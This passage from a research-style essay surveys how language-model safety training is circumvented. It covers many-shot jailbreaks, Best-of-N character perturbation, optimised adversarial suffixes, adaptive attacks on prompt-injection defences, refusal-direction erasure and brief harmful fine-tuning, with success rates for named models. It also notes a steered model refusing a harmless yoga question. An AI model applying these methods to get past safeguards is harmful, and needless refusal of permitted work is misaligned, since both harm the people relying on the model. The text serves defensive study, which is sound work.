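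This is far more text than three sentences. With the same α and ε as in the worked example, a model that really needed 128 exchanges would have a β of at most 0.12 per exchange. The examples don't have to be about the attacker's target topic. Examples from a range of other harmful topics worked about as well, but examples from a single other topic failed.

Anil and colleagues found that the average negative log-probability of a harmful response follows a power law in the number of examples n:

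−log P = C · n^(−b) + K

In a simple mixture, −log P should fall by β with each example until the ill-behaved component dominates, and then level off. Under the power law, each example instead lowers −log P by less than the one before. If b is 0.5 and K is zero, for example, halving −log P always takes four times as many examples.

Ordinary supervised and reinforcement learning raised the curve but did not reduce the exponent b. Harmful answers became rarer when the prompt had no examples, but adding examples still made them more likely at the same rate. The same happened when Anil and colleagues trained on attacks with up to ten examples and tested on longer ones. These results suggest that the attack still works after training if the prompt can be long enough. They don't support the conjecture that training makes suppressed behaviour easier to bring back, since the exponent hardly changed.

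Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got a better result by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 conversations, some of them many-shot attacks that ended with the assistant refusing or otherwise behaving properly. On three of four test sets, harmful responses no longer became more likely as examples accumulated, and the attack almost never worked at the maximum length. The model could still learn harmless tasks from examples in the prompt. The fine-tuned model resembles the imaginary one whose bad behaviour never becomes more likely as the prompt gets longer.

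The two findings may be compatible, because Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with up to 65 examples and tested with at most 48. They didn't test whether the resistance holds for attacks longer than those in training. On the fourth test set, the slope remained, and they estimate that the attack would start to work again at about 256 examples, which would take roughly four times the 8,192 tokens they allowed.

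More examples don't always help the attacker even without special training. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) reports attack success rates for three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba:

| Model | No examples | 4 examples | 32 examples | 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | 0% | 14% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 34% | 75% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

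Only the smallest model shows anything like the expected rise. In a separate test, the largest model had a success rate of zero even with 2,048 examples. Anil and colleagues had found the opposite pattern in the Claude 2.0 family, where larger models learned faster from examples. One possible explanation is that the larger Qwen models have learned to refuse long lists of harmful requests, which are also evidence of an attack. These failures are a reason not to treat every harmful example as a fixed amount of evidence for an ill-behaved component. They are consistent with Wolf and colleagues' theorem, which is only that some effective prompt exists.

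### What training changes in a Bayesian model

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tried to measure which part of the Bayesian calculation safety training changes. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. In their simplest version, the probability of the next example of a behaviour after n examples is

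p = [ρ₁ · a^(Kn+1) + ρ₂ · b^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₁ · a^(Kn) + ρ₂ · b^(Kn)]

Here ρ₁ is the prior weight of the component that produces the behaviour, ρ₂ is the weight of the alternative, a and b are the probabilities that the two components give to each example, and K measures how efficiently the model learns from examples. The prior ρ₁ corresponds to Wolf and colleagues' α, and K · log(a/b) corresponds to β.

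They trained small models on artificial text from five random sources, then fine-tuned them on one source alone. After a certain amount of fine-tuning, the prior shifted abruptly to the favoured source, and larger models needed more fine-tuning before this happened. Besides changing the prior, DPO lowered the probabilities that the model gave to typical text from each source, including the favoured one, which is another case of likelihood displacement.

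Arora and colleagues compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction tuning had reduced the prior for harmful behaviour, but with enough examples the weight of that behaviour still rose to nearly 1. They conclude that this kind of training mostly changes how likely the model is to start on a harmful task and leaves its knowledge of the task unchanged. That would explain why Anil and colleagues found that the curve shifted without changing slope.

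The conclusion depends on the Bayesian formula being the right description, and the data don't clearly favour it over other formulas. Across seven instruction-tuned models, its average error was 0.163 (as a fraction of the mean), against 0.168 for a power law and 0.160 for a logistic curve, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. On the artificial text, it did better at predicting results for long prompts from results for short ones. Arora and colleagues say their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but don't prove it.

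*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) tests the Bayesian account in another way, by changing the prior and the evidence separately. In logarithms, the formula for the odds becomes

log[w/(1 − w)] = log[α/(1 − α)] + βn

Examples in the prompt change the equation's second term. The researchers propose that activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to the model's internal activations, changes the first. If so, steering should shift the number of examples needed for the model to adopt a persona, in proportion to the vector's strength. They found this shift in five experiments with personas, along with the sudden S-shaped rise that the equation predicts.

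*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) says the mechanism behind many-shot jailbreaking is still unexplained. It treats the examples as a kind of temporary fine-tuning that gradually moves the model away from its safety training, and proposes countering them with a single fixed safety demonstration. If one demonstration can offset hundreds of harmful ones, the simplest Bayesian account is wrong to give every example equal weight. Anil and colleagues' tests of prompt-based defences also suggest that the number of examples alone doesn't determine how often an attack succeeds. A 205-example attack succeeded 61 percent of the time with no defence, 54 percent with examples of refusals placed before the prompt, and 2 percent with a written warning placed before and after it.

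## What repeated sampling and adversarial search find

Someone who wants an output that safety training has made rare can ask for it repeatedly or search for a prompt that makes it common. The output's default probability determines how many attempts asking repeatedly takes on average, but not how much searching is needed to find such a prompt, so a model can resist one approach and fail against the other.

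### How often a rare output turns up

Suppose a prompt produces a harmful answer with probability p on each attempt, independently of the other attempts. All n attempts miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the worked example with a KL penalty, the harmful answer ended with a default probability p of 1 in 88,000. With 100,000 samples, the chance of at least one harmful output is about 68 percent. A 50 percent chance takes about 0.69/p samples, or 61,000 here, and a 95 percent chance takes about 3/p, or 264,000. If training makes the answer ten times rarer, an attacker who only resamples needs ten times as many samples for the same chance of success. A developer whose million users each send the request once can expect about 11 of them to get the harmful answer.

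The formula fails when the attempts aren't independent. Under greedy decoding, the same prompt always gets the same response, so a second attempt adds nothing. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) notes that repeated attempts count only if something varies between them, either the prompt or the behaviour of the model and its defences. It recommends checking how many of the responses are distinct.

An average value of p can also mislead. Suppose p is 1 in 100 for half of a set of requests and 1 in a million for the other half. The average is about 1 in 200, and with that value the formula would predict that 1,000 samples per request break 99 percent of the set. They would actually break about half, because nearly all the easy requests would succeed and almost none of the hard ones would.

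### Estimating probabilities too small to observe

A tester who sees no harmful output in n samples can set an upper limit on p, but cannot tell whether p is one in a million or one in a trillion. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared methods meant to improve on sampling with the same amount of computing. They used very small transformers, with one, two or four layers, and estimated the probability that a random input would make a particular token the greedy choice.

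They first ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to learn the true probabilities, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could then run the model only 65,536 times, which is usually too few to see such a token.

One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from an altered distribution in which the token appears more often, then corrects for the change. If the altered distribution makes an input 1,000 times as likely, each success with that input counts as one thousandth of a success. The other approach, activation extrapolation, records the network's final internal vectors, splits each into two parts and treats the parts as independent. Recombining the parts of different vectors turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the token.

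Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was more accurate. But importance sampling works only if it finds some inputs that produce the token. Wu and Hilton describe a model where it would fail because the output is a cryptographic hash of the input. Finding an input with a chosen hash is infeasible, even though the probability that a random input has that hash is easy to calculate. In such a model, a prompt that produces a given harmful output would almost certainly exist, but no attacker could feasibly find it.

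Their experiments covered single tokens, whereas harmful answers are long. A successful search also doesn't show how common failures are. A follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), distinguishes finding failures from estimating their frequency, and presents its method as a way to measure failures, not to prevent them.

### Forecasting from a small test

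Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict what a large deployment would reveal from a test hundreds of times smaller. They define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that the model responds to it with the behaviour in question. If the model answers n queries once each, and their elicitation probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

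1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Much of this risk usually comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n reaches. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests a law for how this level rises with n:

−log Q(n) = C · n^(−k)

The constants C and k come from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01 percent, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 percent. The logarithm of the probability halves between these two points, and under the law it halves again each time the number of queries grows tenfold. One query in 10,000 should then reach 10 percent, and one in 100,000 should reach 32 percent. A developer who tried 100 of these queries once each would almost certainly see nothing wrong.

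Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They measured how likely four Anthropic models, two of them without safety training, were to respond with one specific harmful sentence. Using 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability of that response among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time. In a narrower set of misuse forecasts, which used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, they were within a factor of ten 86 percent of the time.

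The average error in the first set was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the main method. A developer who underestimates the risk may release an unsafe model.

In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted a response as a success if it contained a key term. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. Sampling whole responses is closer to real misuse, although a response can contain the key term and still be useless.

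All these forecasts assume later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. They suit a developer worried about a large number of users, or about attackers who send prompts without learning from the results. An attacker who uses each failure to choose the next prompt will soon be sending queries from a different distribution.

### Random changes to the prompt

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) studied an attack only slightly more complex than repeating the same request in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. A program randomly changes characters in a harmful request, sends the altered version, and repeats the process until it gets a harmful response or reaches a limit of N attempts. The attacker only needs control of the prompt.

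Of 159 requests from HarmBench, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful response to 0.6 percent when asked once in plain wording, and to 78 percent when given up to 10,000 altered versions of each. For Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the service's optional safety filter switched off, the figures were 0 and 50 percent. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a harmful response to 50 percent within 100 attempts, which cost $9, and to 89 percent within 10,000. People checked the responses flagged as harmful but counted incomplete answers as successes if they contained relevant information.

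The success rate rose with N roughly according to

−log(success rate) = a · N^(−b)

Curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the final success rate with an average error of 4.6 percentage points across text, image and audio attacks.

Differences between requests can explain why success rises this slowly. If every request had the same p, the share of unbroken requests would shrink exponentially. But if p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share unbroken after n attempts would average 1/(n + 1), which is 10 percent after 9 attempts and 1 percent after 99. The share falls more slowly in this case because the requests with the lowest p stay unbroken for many attempts.

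*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the power law, finding that success rates do not follow it cleanly. Other researchers had reported that the power law gives way to exponential growth at large N, and the paper shows that the limited size of the datasets could produce this effect. In a set of 159 requests, one has the smallest p, and once the others have succeeded, the chance that this one has not shrinks exponentially with N. The fitted curve is therefore a useful summary of one benchmark over the tested range, but a poor basis for predicting results after a million attempts. It also cannot show that every request would eventually succeed, because the formula assumes that the success rate approaches 100 percent.

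Changing characters at random was a crude search for better prompts, as well as a way to draw more samples. With 500 attempts per request, altered prompts got harmful responses to between 3.5 and 22 times as many requests as resending the same prompt did, depending on the model. When Hughes and colleagues took altered text prompts that had worked and sent each one 100 more times, they got harmful responses about 30 percent of the time on average, and 46 percent of the time for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For most models, a harmful response was still not the most likely outcome, but it was far more common than with the unaltered request.

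With random changes alone, the search took about 6,000 attempts to reach a 74 percent success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding examples of compliance to the prompt, a technique called many-shot prompting, reduced this to 274.

### Optimising a suffix

A search can use much more information than whether the last attempt worked. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, treated jailbreaking as an optimisation problem. They left the harmful request x unchanged, appended a suffix s of 20 tokens, and looked for the suffix that minimised

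−log P(y* | x, s)

where y* is a short target text. Minimising this loss means maximising the probability that the model's response begins with y*.

The search looks for a suffix that makes the model begin its response by agreeing to help and restating the request. A complete harmful answer would be a less suitable target because a request has many possible answers, and the one chosen might be unlikely for that model even if it would readily give another. A complete answer also fits only one request, while the suffix is meant to work for many. Once a response has begun with agreement, the model usually goes on to provide the answer. This fits the earlier point that supervised refusal training does not directly change how a response continues after it has begun to comply.

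Including the request in the target keeps the response on the subject. If the target had been a single word of agreement, a suffix could have produced it with an instruction to forget the request and do something harmless instead.

Tokens are discrete, so the search cannot improve a suffix through small, continuous changes. Zou and colleagues used greedy coordinate gradient search, testing 512 token replacements at each of 500 steps, or about 256,000 in all. Bhargava and colleagues later used the same method to measure reachable sets. Computing the gradients requires access to the model's weights, but anyone can paste the finished suffix into a prompt.

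In the exact-string test, the model had to output a specific harmful text. These texts averaged 16 tokens, and the optimised tokens made up the entire prompt. In the behaviour test, any reasonable attempt to carry out the harmful request counted as a success. The tests targeted two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2 7B Chat, run without outside filters.

| Test | Vicuna-7B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
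| Exact string, separate prompt for each | 88% | 57% |
| Harmful behaviour, separate suffix for each request | 99% | 56% |
| Harmful behaviour, one suffix for 100 new requests | 98% | 84% |

The exact-string results are the more direct evidence about reachability, since nobody has to judge whether a response counts. For over half the strings tested, some prompt made a safety-trained Llama 2 output text that developers would never want it to produce. This doesn't show that the model contained dangerous knowledge. The prompts were longer than the average string, so most of these strings would not count as memorised under Schwarzschild and colleagues' compression test.

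The 43 percent of strings that the search missed may or may not be reachable. Zou and colleagues also ran AutoPrompt, an earlier method, on the same model with the same number of steps and candidates, and it found prompts for only 3 percent of the strings. A tester who had only AutoPrompt could have concluded that nearly all the strings were unreachable, although a moderately better search reached more than half. In the behaviour tests on Llama 2, separate searches for each request succeeded 56 percent of the time, but a single suffix optimised on 25 requests at once worked for 84 percent of new ones. Many of the separate searches that failed therefore probably missed a suffix that would have worked.

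Suffixes optimised on open models also worked on commercial systems whose weights the researchers had never seen. The researchers tried several suffixes on each of 388 requests and counted a success if any suffix worked. They succeeded on 86.6 percent of requests with GPT-3.5, 46.9 percent with GPT-4 and 2.1 percent with Claude 2, compared with 1.8, 8.0 and 0 percent without a suffix. The rate for GPT-3.5 may be high partly because the researchers optimised the suffixes using Vicuna, an open model trained on ChatGPT's responses.

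These figures describe models from 2023. In June 2026, the Italian research institute AI4I ran four families of automated attack against two newer models from Anthropic, using 7,826 harmful requests. AI4I's *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) reports that attacks that disguise a request in a fixed way had almost stopped working. The strongest attack that adapted to the model's responses still succeeded against Opus 4.8 on more than 11 percent of requests. Both models are closed, so the results reflect any filters Anthropic runs as well as the training.

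### Defences that hold until the attacker adapts

A low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks may mean only that the developer prepared for that list. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) designed a new attack for each of 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. They used gradients, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and an online competition with more than 500 human participants. The new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

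Several of the defences concern prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email, and so turns the model against its own user. These tests measure whether a model can ignore an instruction, and have little to do with whether it has lost dangerous knowledge. But they show how much the measured strength of a defence depends on the attack:

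| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text in the prompt | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 2% | 96% |

Circuit Breakers is a training method meant to stop a model from continuing with harmful output. Hughes and colleagues used 10,000 random variations to get harmful answers from a model trained this way on 52 percent of HarmBench requests. Nasr and colleagues later reached 100 percent by using reinforcement learning to train another model to write the attacks. Harmful answers to the 48 percent of requests where random variation failed were therefore still possible to elicit.

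Filters placed around the model did little better. Three of the four that Nasr and colleagues tested failed more than 90 percent of the time, and the fourth failed 71 percent. These were mostly small classifiers, much simpler than the layered safeguards some companies now use.

Human attackers can still outperform automated attacks. On a subset of the tasks, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time. A team that reports only automated attacks may therefore be overstating the strength of its defence.

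Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous computing resources to find out whether each defence could be broken, and they say they did not study how hard it was. Their results are strong evidence against claims that no effective prompt exists, but they don't show how hard an attack would be for a criminal with little time and money.

### The effort needed against frontier systems

Tests of commercial systems are meant to measure how much effort it takes to get a prohibited output. Nearly all of them cover the whole product, meaning the trained model plus any filters and monitoring the company has added.

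AISI reported that experts needed 10 minutes to get past one system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to get past another's, a fortyfold difference. A publicly known technique worked on the first system, while the second required a new one. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer.

The improvement is uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the leader of AISI's red team, reports that breaking a model's safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. It also reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. AISI found that a model's scientific ability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in its resistance to attack. It attributes the gains to the work companies put into their defences, so there is little reason to expect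 resistance to improve automatically as models get smarter.

More recent results are mixed. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that the red team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. AISI has also automated part of this work with a program, announced in February 2026, that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

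*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) explains how FAR.AI got the dollar figures mentioned earlier. The team collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from public sources, which combine into more than 100 million distinct attacks. In each of five domains, they tested every system against 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. The table counts the attacks that were universal in at least one domain.

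| System | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Results differ greatly between companies, and newer models aren't always safer. The expert's attacks found universal biology jailbreaks in Grok 4.3 but none in its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, they found a similar or greater number in Grok 4.5.

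Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks does not show that none exist. The 95 percent upper limit on their share is 0.3 percent, or about 300,000 out of 100 million combinations. The automated graders also missed nearly 24 percent of the true jailbreaks in a sample labelled by people. At that rate, an attack that worked on 95 percent of requests would score about 73 percent, just below the 75 percent threshold for a universal jailbreak. The biggest limitation is that the testers deliberately excluded attacks that adapt to the system's responses, because these required too many resources to run at this scale. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the most robust systems.

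Attackers had broken versions of both systems that have zeros in the table. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after its public release, because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic dealt with the problem. FAR.AI's test took place two weeks later.

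AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. AISI found these jailbreaks even though OpenAI had run its own automated search, which Forkast reports used more than 700,000 GPU hours, equivalent to running one high-end chip for 80 years.

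### Whether a higher cost is protection

Skilled attackers have broken every system they have tested seriously, which could mean that safety training has removed nothing. The best evidence for this reading is AISI's report that its universal jailbreaks extract prohibited information nearly as accurate as that from a similarly capable model with no safeguards. If training had erased the knowledge, the jailbroken answers should have been noticeably worse.

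This is good evidence about the subjects that AISI tested, but it doesn't extend to every possible output. A jailbreak can count as universal in FAR.AI's test while failing on almost a quarter of the requests. Nobody has shown whether prompts exist for the strings that Zou and colleagues' experiment missed. "Every system has been broken" means that some prompts produce some harmful behaviour in every system, which is a weaker claim than that every harmful output has a prompt that produces it.

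On the other reading, the growing effort needed to break a safeguard is a real form of protection. People judge safes the same way, by how long a burglar needs to open them. An attack that takes an expert seven hours will stop many people who would have spent 10 minutes. A long search also involves many suspicious requests, which gives the company a chance to detect the attacker and close the account. AISI argues that delay has value even if a safeguard eventually fails, because it gives society time to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available.

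Nasr and colleagues accept that computational difficulty can provide security, but distinguish the difficulty of breaking a cipher from that of running a cluster of chips for a day. Decades of study let a cipher's designers estimate how much work the best attack would take. The cost of a jailbreak reflects only the methods people have tried so far, and it can fall sharply when someone invents a better one, as the cost of eliciting exact strings did between AutoPrompt and Zou and colleagues' method. Attackers can also share the cost of a universal jailbreak. One that costs $14,000 to find works out at $14 each for 1,000 people, until the company notices and blocks it. An attacker who can use any capable model can choose the one that costs $58 to break.

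Both readings can be right, because the first is evidence that effective prompts exist and the second is evidence that some of them have become hard to find. The second seems to me to matter more than the first for hosted systems, where companies can watch for attacks and fix weaknesses, and less for open-weight models, where they can't do either.

It is much less clear how much of the added difficulty comes from safety training. AISI links the progress on biological misuse to several measures companies introduced together, including new training methods, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks. The gap between five hours for biology and 10 minutes for other subjects suggests that defences aimed at biology account for much of the increase, and AISI notes that some monitoring models cover only one category of request. When researchers tested safety training without the other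 measures, as with Llama 2 and Circuit Breakers, a determined search usually succeeded.

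## What safety training leaves in the network

AISI's jailbreaks extracted answers nearly as accurate as those of a model without safeguards, which suggests that the knowledge a model refuses to share stays in its weights. Researchers can check this more directly in open models by comparing a network before and after safety training, switching off some of its internal signals, or training it a little further to see what behavior returns. Most of the basic experiments date from 2024 and used models that are now old. Later work has generally confirmed that the harmful capabilities remain, but has corrected some early explanations of how refusal works.

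### Toxic features that stay in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, before and after DPO taught it to avoid toxic language. Each feed-forward layer of a transformer adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to each token's vector:

output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …  where  mᵢ = f(kᵢ · x)

Here x is the incoming vector, vᵢ is the vector neuron i contributes, kᵢ determines which inputs activate that neuron, and f is a function that stays close to zero for negative inputs. Some of the vᵢ make insults and obscenities more likely. To find them, Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier on about 560,000 labelled comments and looked for vᵢ that pointed in nearly the same direction as the classifier's vector.

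DPO reduced the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but barely changed the weights. Each part of the network kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, where 1 means an identical direction. The toxic vectors were still there, but many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the input to the toxic neurons so that it activated them less. Making seven of those neurons easier to activate raised the score back to 0.458.

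In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) showed that changes to the most toxic neurons explain only part of DPO's effect. They took four models without DPO and set the 256 most toxic neurons in each to their activations after DPO. This reproduced 24 percent of the effect in GPT-2 medium, but only about 3 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. DPO had slightly shifted the activations of neurons across the whole network, a little over half of them away from toxicity and the rest towards it. Copying all the shifts away from toxicity reproduced between 85 and 121 percent of the effect, depending on the model.

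The correction changes the explanation of how DPO suppresses toxicity. Yang and colleagues also found the vectors almost unchanged, so it doesn't challenge the finding that the toxic features survive. But it weakens the evidence from reactivating seven neurons. Turning up toxic neurons might make any model more toxic, so the experiment shows that these neurons still work but doesn't show that DPO acted mainly on them.

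### How the network separates unsafe requests

A model that refuses harmful requests also has to tell them apart from harmless ones. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied this using an artificial language in which every instruction combines an operation with an object, and only the combination can be harmful. For example, designing a bicycle and explaining the history of bombs are both fine, but designing a bomb is not.

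They trained small transformers on this language and then applied supervised safety training, DPO or unlearning. All three methods made small changes to the feed-forward weights that mainly affected unsafe inputs. The changes pushed those inputs towards the weights' null space, the set of vectors that a weight matrix turns into zero. For example, a matrix that keeps only the first of two coordinates turns (0, 5) into zero, so the next layer receives nothing from that input. Safe and unsafe inputs ended up in separate clusters.

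Jailbreaks produced activations closer to those of safe inputs, so they did not trigger the learned change. Jain and colleagues ran similar analyses on Llama 2 and Llama 3, using 500 safe and unsafe instructions, to check whether the pattern also held outside the artificial language. In that language, the model learned to answer every unsafe input with one fixed token, which is a much simpler task than deciding when and how to refuse a person.

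### Directions that control refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a simple way to control refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's internal vectors over 128 harmful instructions and, separately, over 128 harmless ones. They called the difference between the two averages a "refusal direction". Erasing a direction means removing the part of every vector that lies along it, much as setting the first coordinate of (3, 4) to zero leaves (0, 4).

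Erasing the direction mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

On HarmBench, three Qwen models answered 7 to 10 percent of harmful requests before the direction was erased and 78 to 84 percent afterward. With the direction erased, three Llama 2 models answered 61 to 80 percent without a system prompt, but only 4 to 23 percent with their default one. Written instructions could therefore still make the Llama 2 models refuse many requests.

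The models lost very little else. Llama 3 70B's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 79.9 to 79.8 percent. Its score on a truthfulness test fell from 61.8 to 59.5, perhaps because that test covers misinformation and stereotypes, where refusing and answering truthfully overlap. Arditi and colleagues estimate that the computing for a 70-billion-parameter model costs less than $5.

Later work has kept the basic result but found more than a single refusal direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction affects refusal. They also found independent directions, meaning that erasing one hardly changed how strongly the others appeared in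 the network. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing four independent directions together prevented more refusals than erasing the original one.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete questions and of tasks the model cannot do. The cosine similarity between directions was typically only 0.4 to 0.6, yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect: the model refused both harmful and harmless requests more often. The refusals differed mostly in style. Erasing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined about 30 to 50 percent of requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

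The network may also represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for the two in 2025. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

Researchers still use the original method on newer models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracts the refusal direction from Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B and checks it by adding and removing it. The direction now looks more like a convenient way to control refusal than a full description of it. Someone with the weights needs only that control, and the capability scores show that using it leaves the model's knowledge almost intact.

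Prompts can alter the same internal signals. Arditi and colleagues found that one adversarial suffix strongly suppressed the refusal direction in a small Qwen model. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised suffixes to suppress one of the independent directions they had found, and these suffixes jailbroke the model 36 percent of the time. This partly explains how a string of odd tokens can undo safety training without changing the weights.

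### Safety training concentrated in the first few tokens

Safety training also affects some parts of a response more than others. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening times the probability of the rest given that opening. Suppose a model begins to comply with probability 0.5 and then gives a harmful answer with probability 0.4, for a total of 0.2. If training cuts the first probability to one in a million and leaves the second unchanged, the default total falls to 0.4 in a million. But if anything gets the model past the opening, the probability of a harmful answer is still 0.4.

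*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and Gemma chat models, from 2023 and 2024, with their pretrained versions on the text of harmful answers. The probabilities that the chat and pretrained models assigned to tokens differed most at the first few tokens and much less afterwards. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 7B Chat went on to produce harmful content in 42 percent of cases. With 40 tokens, it did so in 57 percent.

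Starting responses with a refusal also makes a pretrained model look safe. Llama 2 7B without safety training gave harmful responses to 69 percent of 330 harmful requests. Supplying the opening words of an apology and refusal reduced the rate to 2 percent, because text that begins with a refusal rarely goes on to comply.

Qi and colleagues attribute this pattern to the training gaps described earlier. Written examples almost never show a response that starts to comply and then refuses, and reinforcement learning rarely samples one.

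Researchers tried to deepen the training by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 artificial examples in which a harmful response switches to a refusal partway through, mixed with ordinary requests. The table shows how often several attacks succeeded before and after this fine-tuning.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
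| Optimised suffix, first set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix, second set of requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, first set of requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, third set of requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The new training almost stopped the attack that most resembled its data, which was supplying the opening of a harmful answer. On the third set of requests, it also almost stopped attacks that varied the sampling settings. Suffixes still worked on almost a fifth of requests, and fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo the training.

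More recent work suggests that standard preference training is still comparatively shallow, but that developers can make it reach deeper. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary DPO with a version that presents its training examples in stages. Across three models, staged training suppressed unsafe responses about three times as much in total. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression on the paper's scale was 3.3 with ordinary DPO and 9.0 with staged training. Ordinary DPO therefore had some effect deep in the response, so "a few tokens deep" describes where the effect is strongest, not a strict cutoff.

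*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model's internal signal of harm becomes clearer as a harmful response gets longer. The signal is weak at the response's own tokens but easy to read if researchers insert the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. A model that has started to comply may therefore still represent the text as harmful without acting on that signal.

### How little further training undoes refusal

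Someone who can change a model's weights can get harmful responses without searching for a prompt that produces them. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The share of test requests that got a harmful response rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two training steps, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six.

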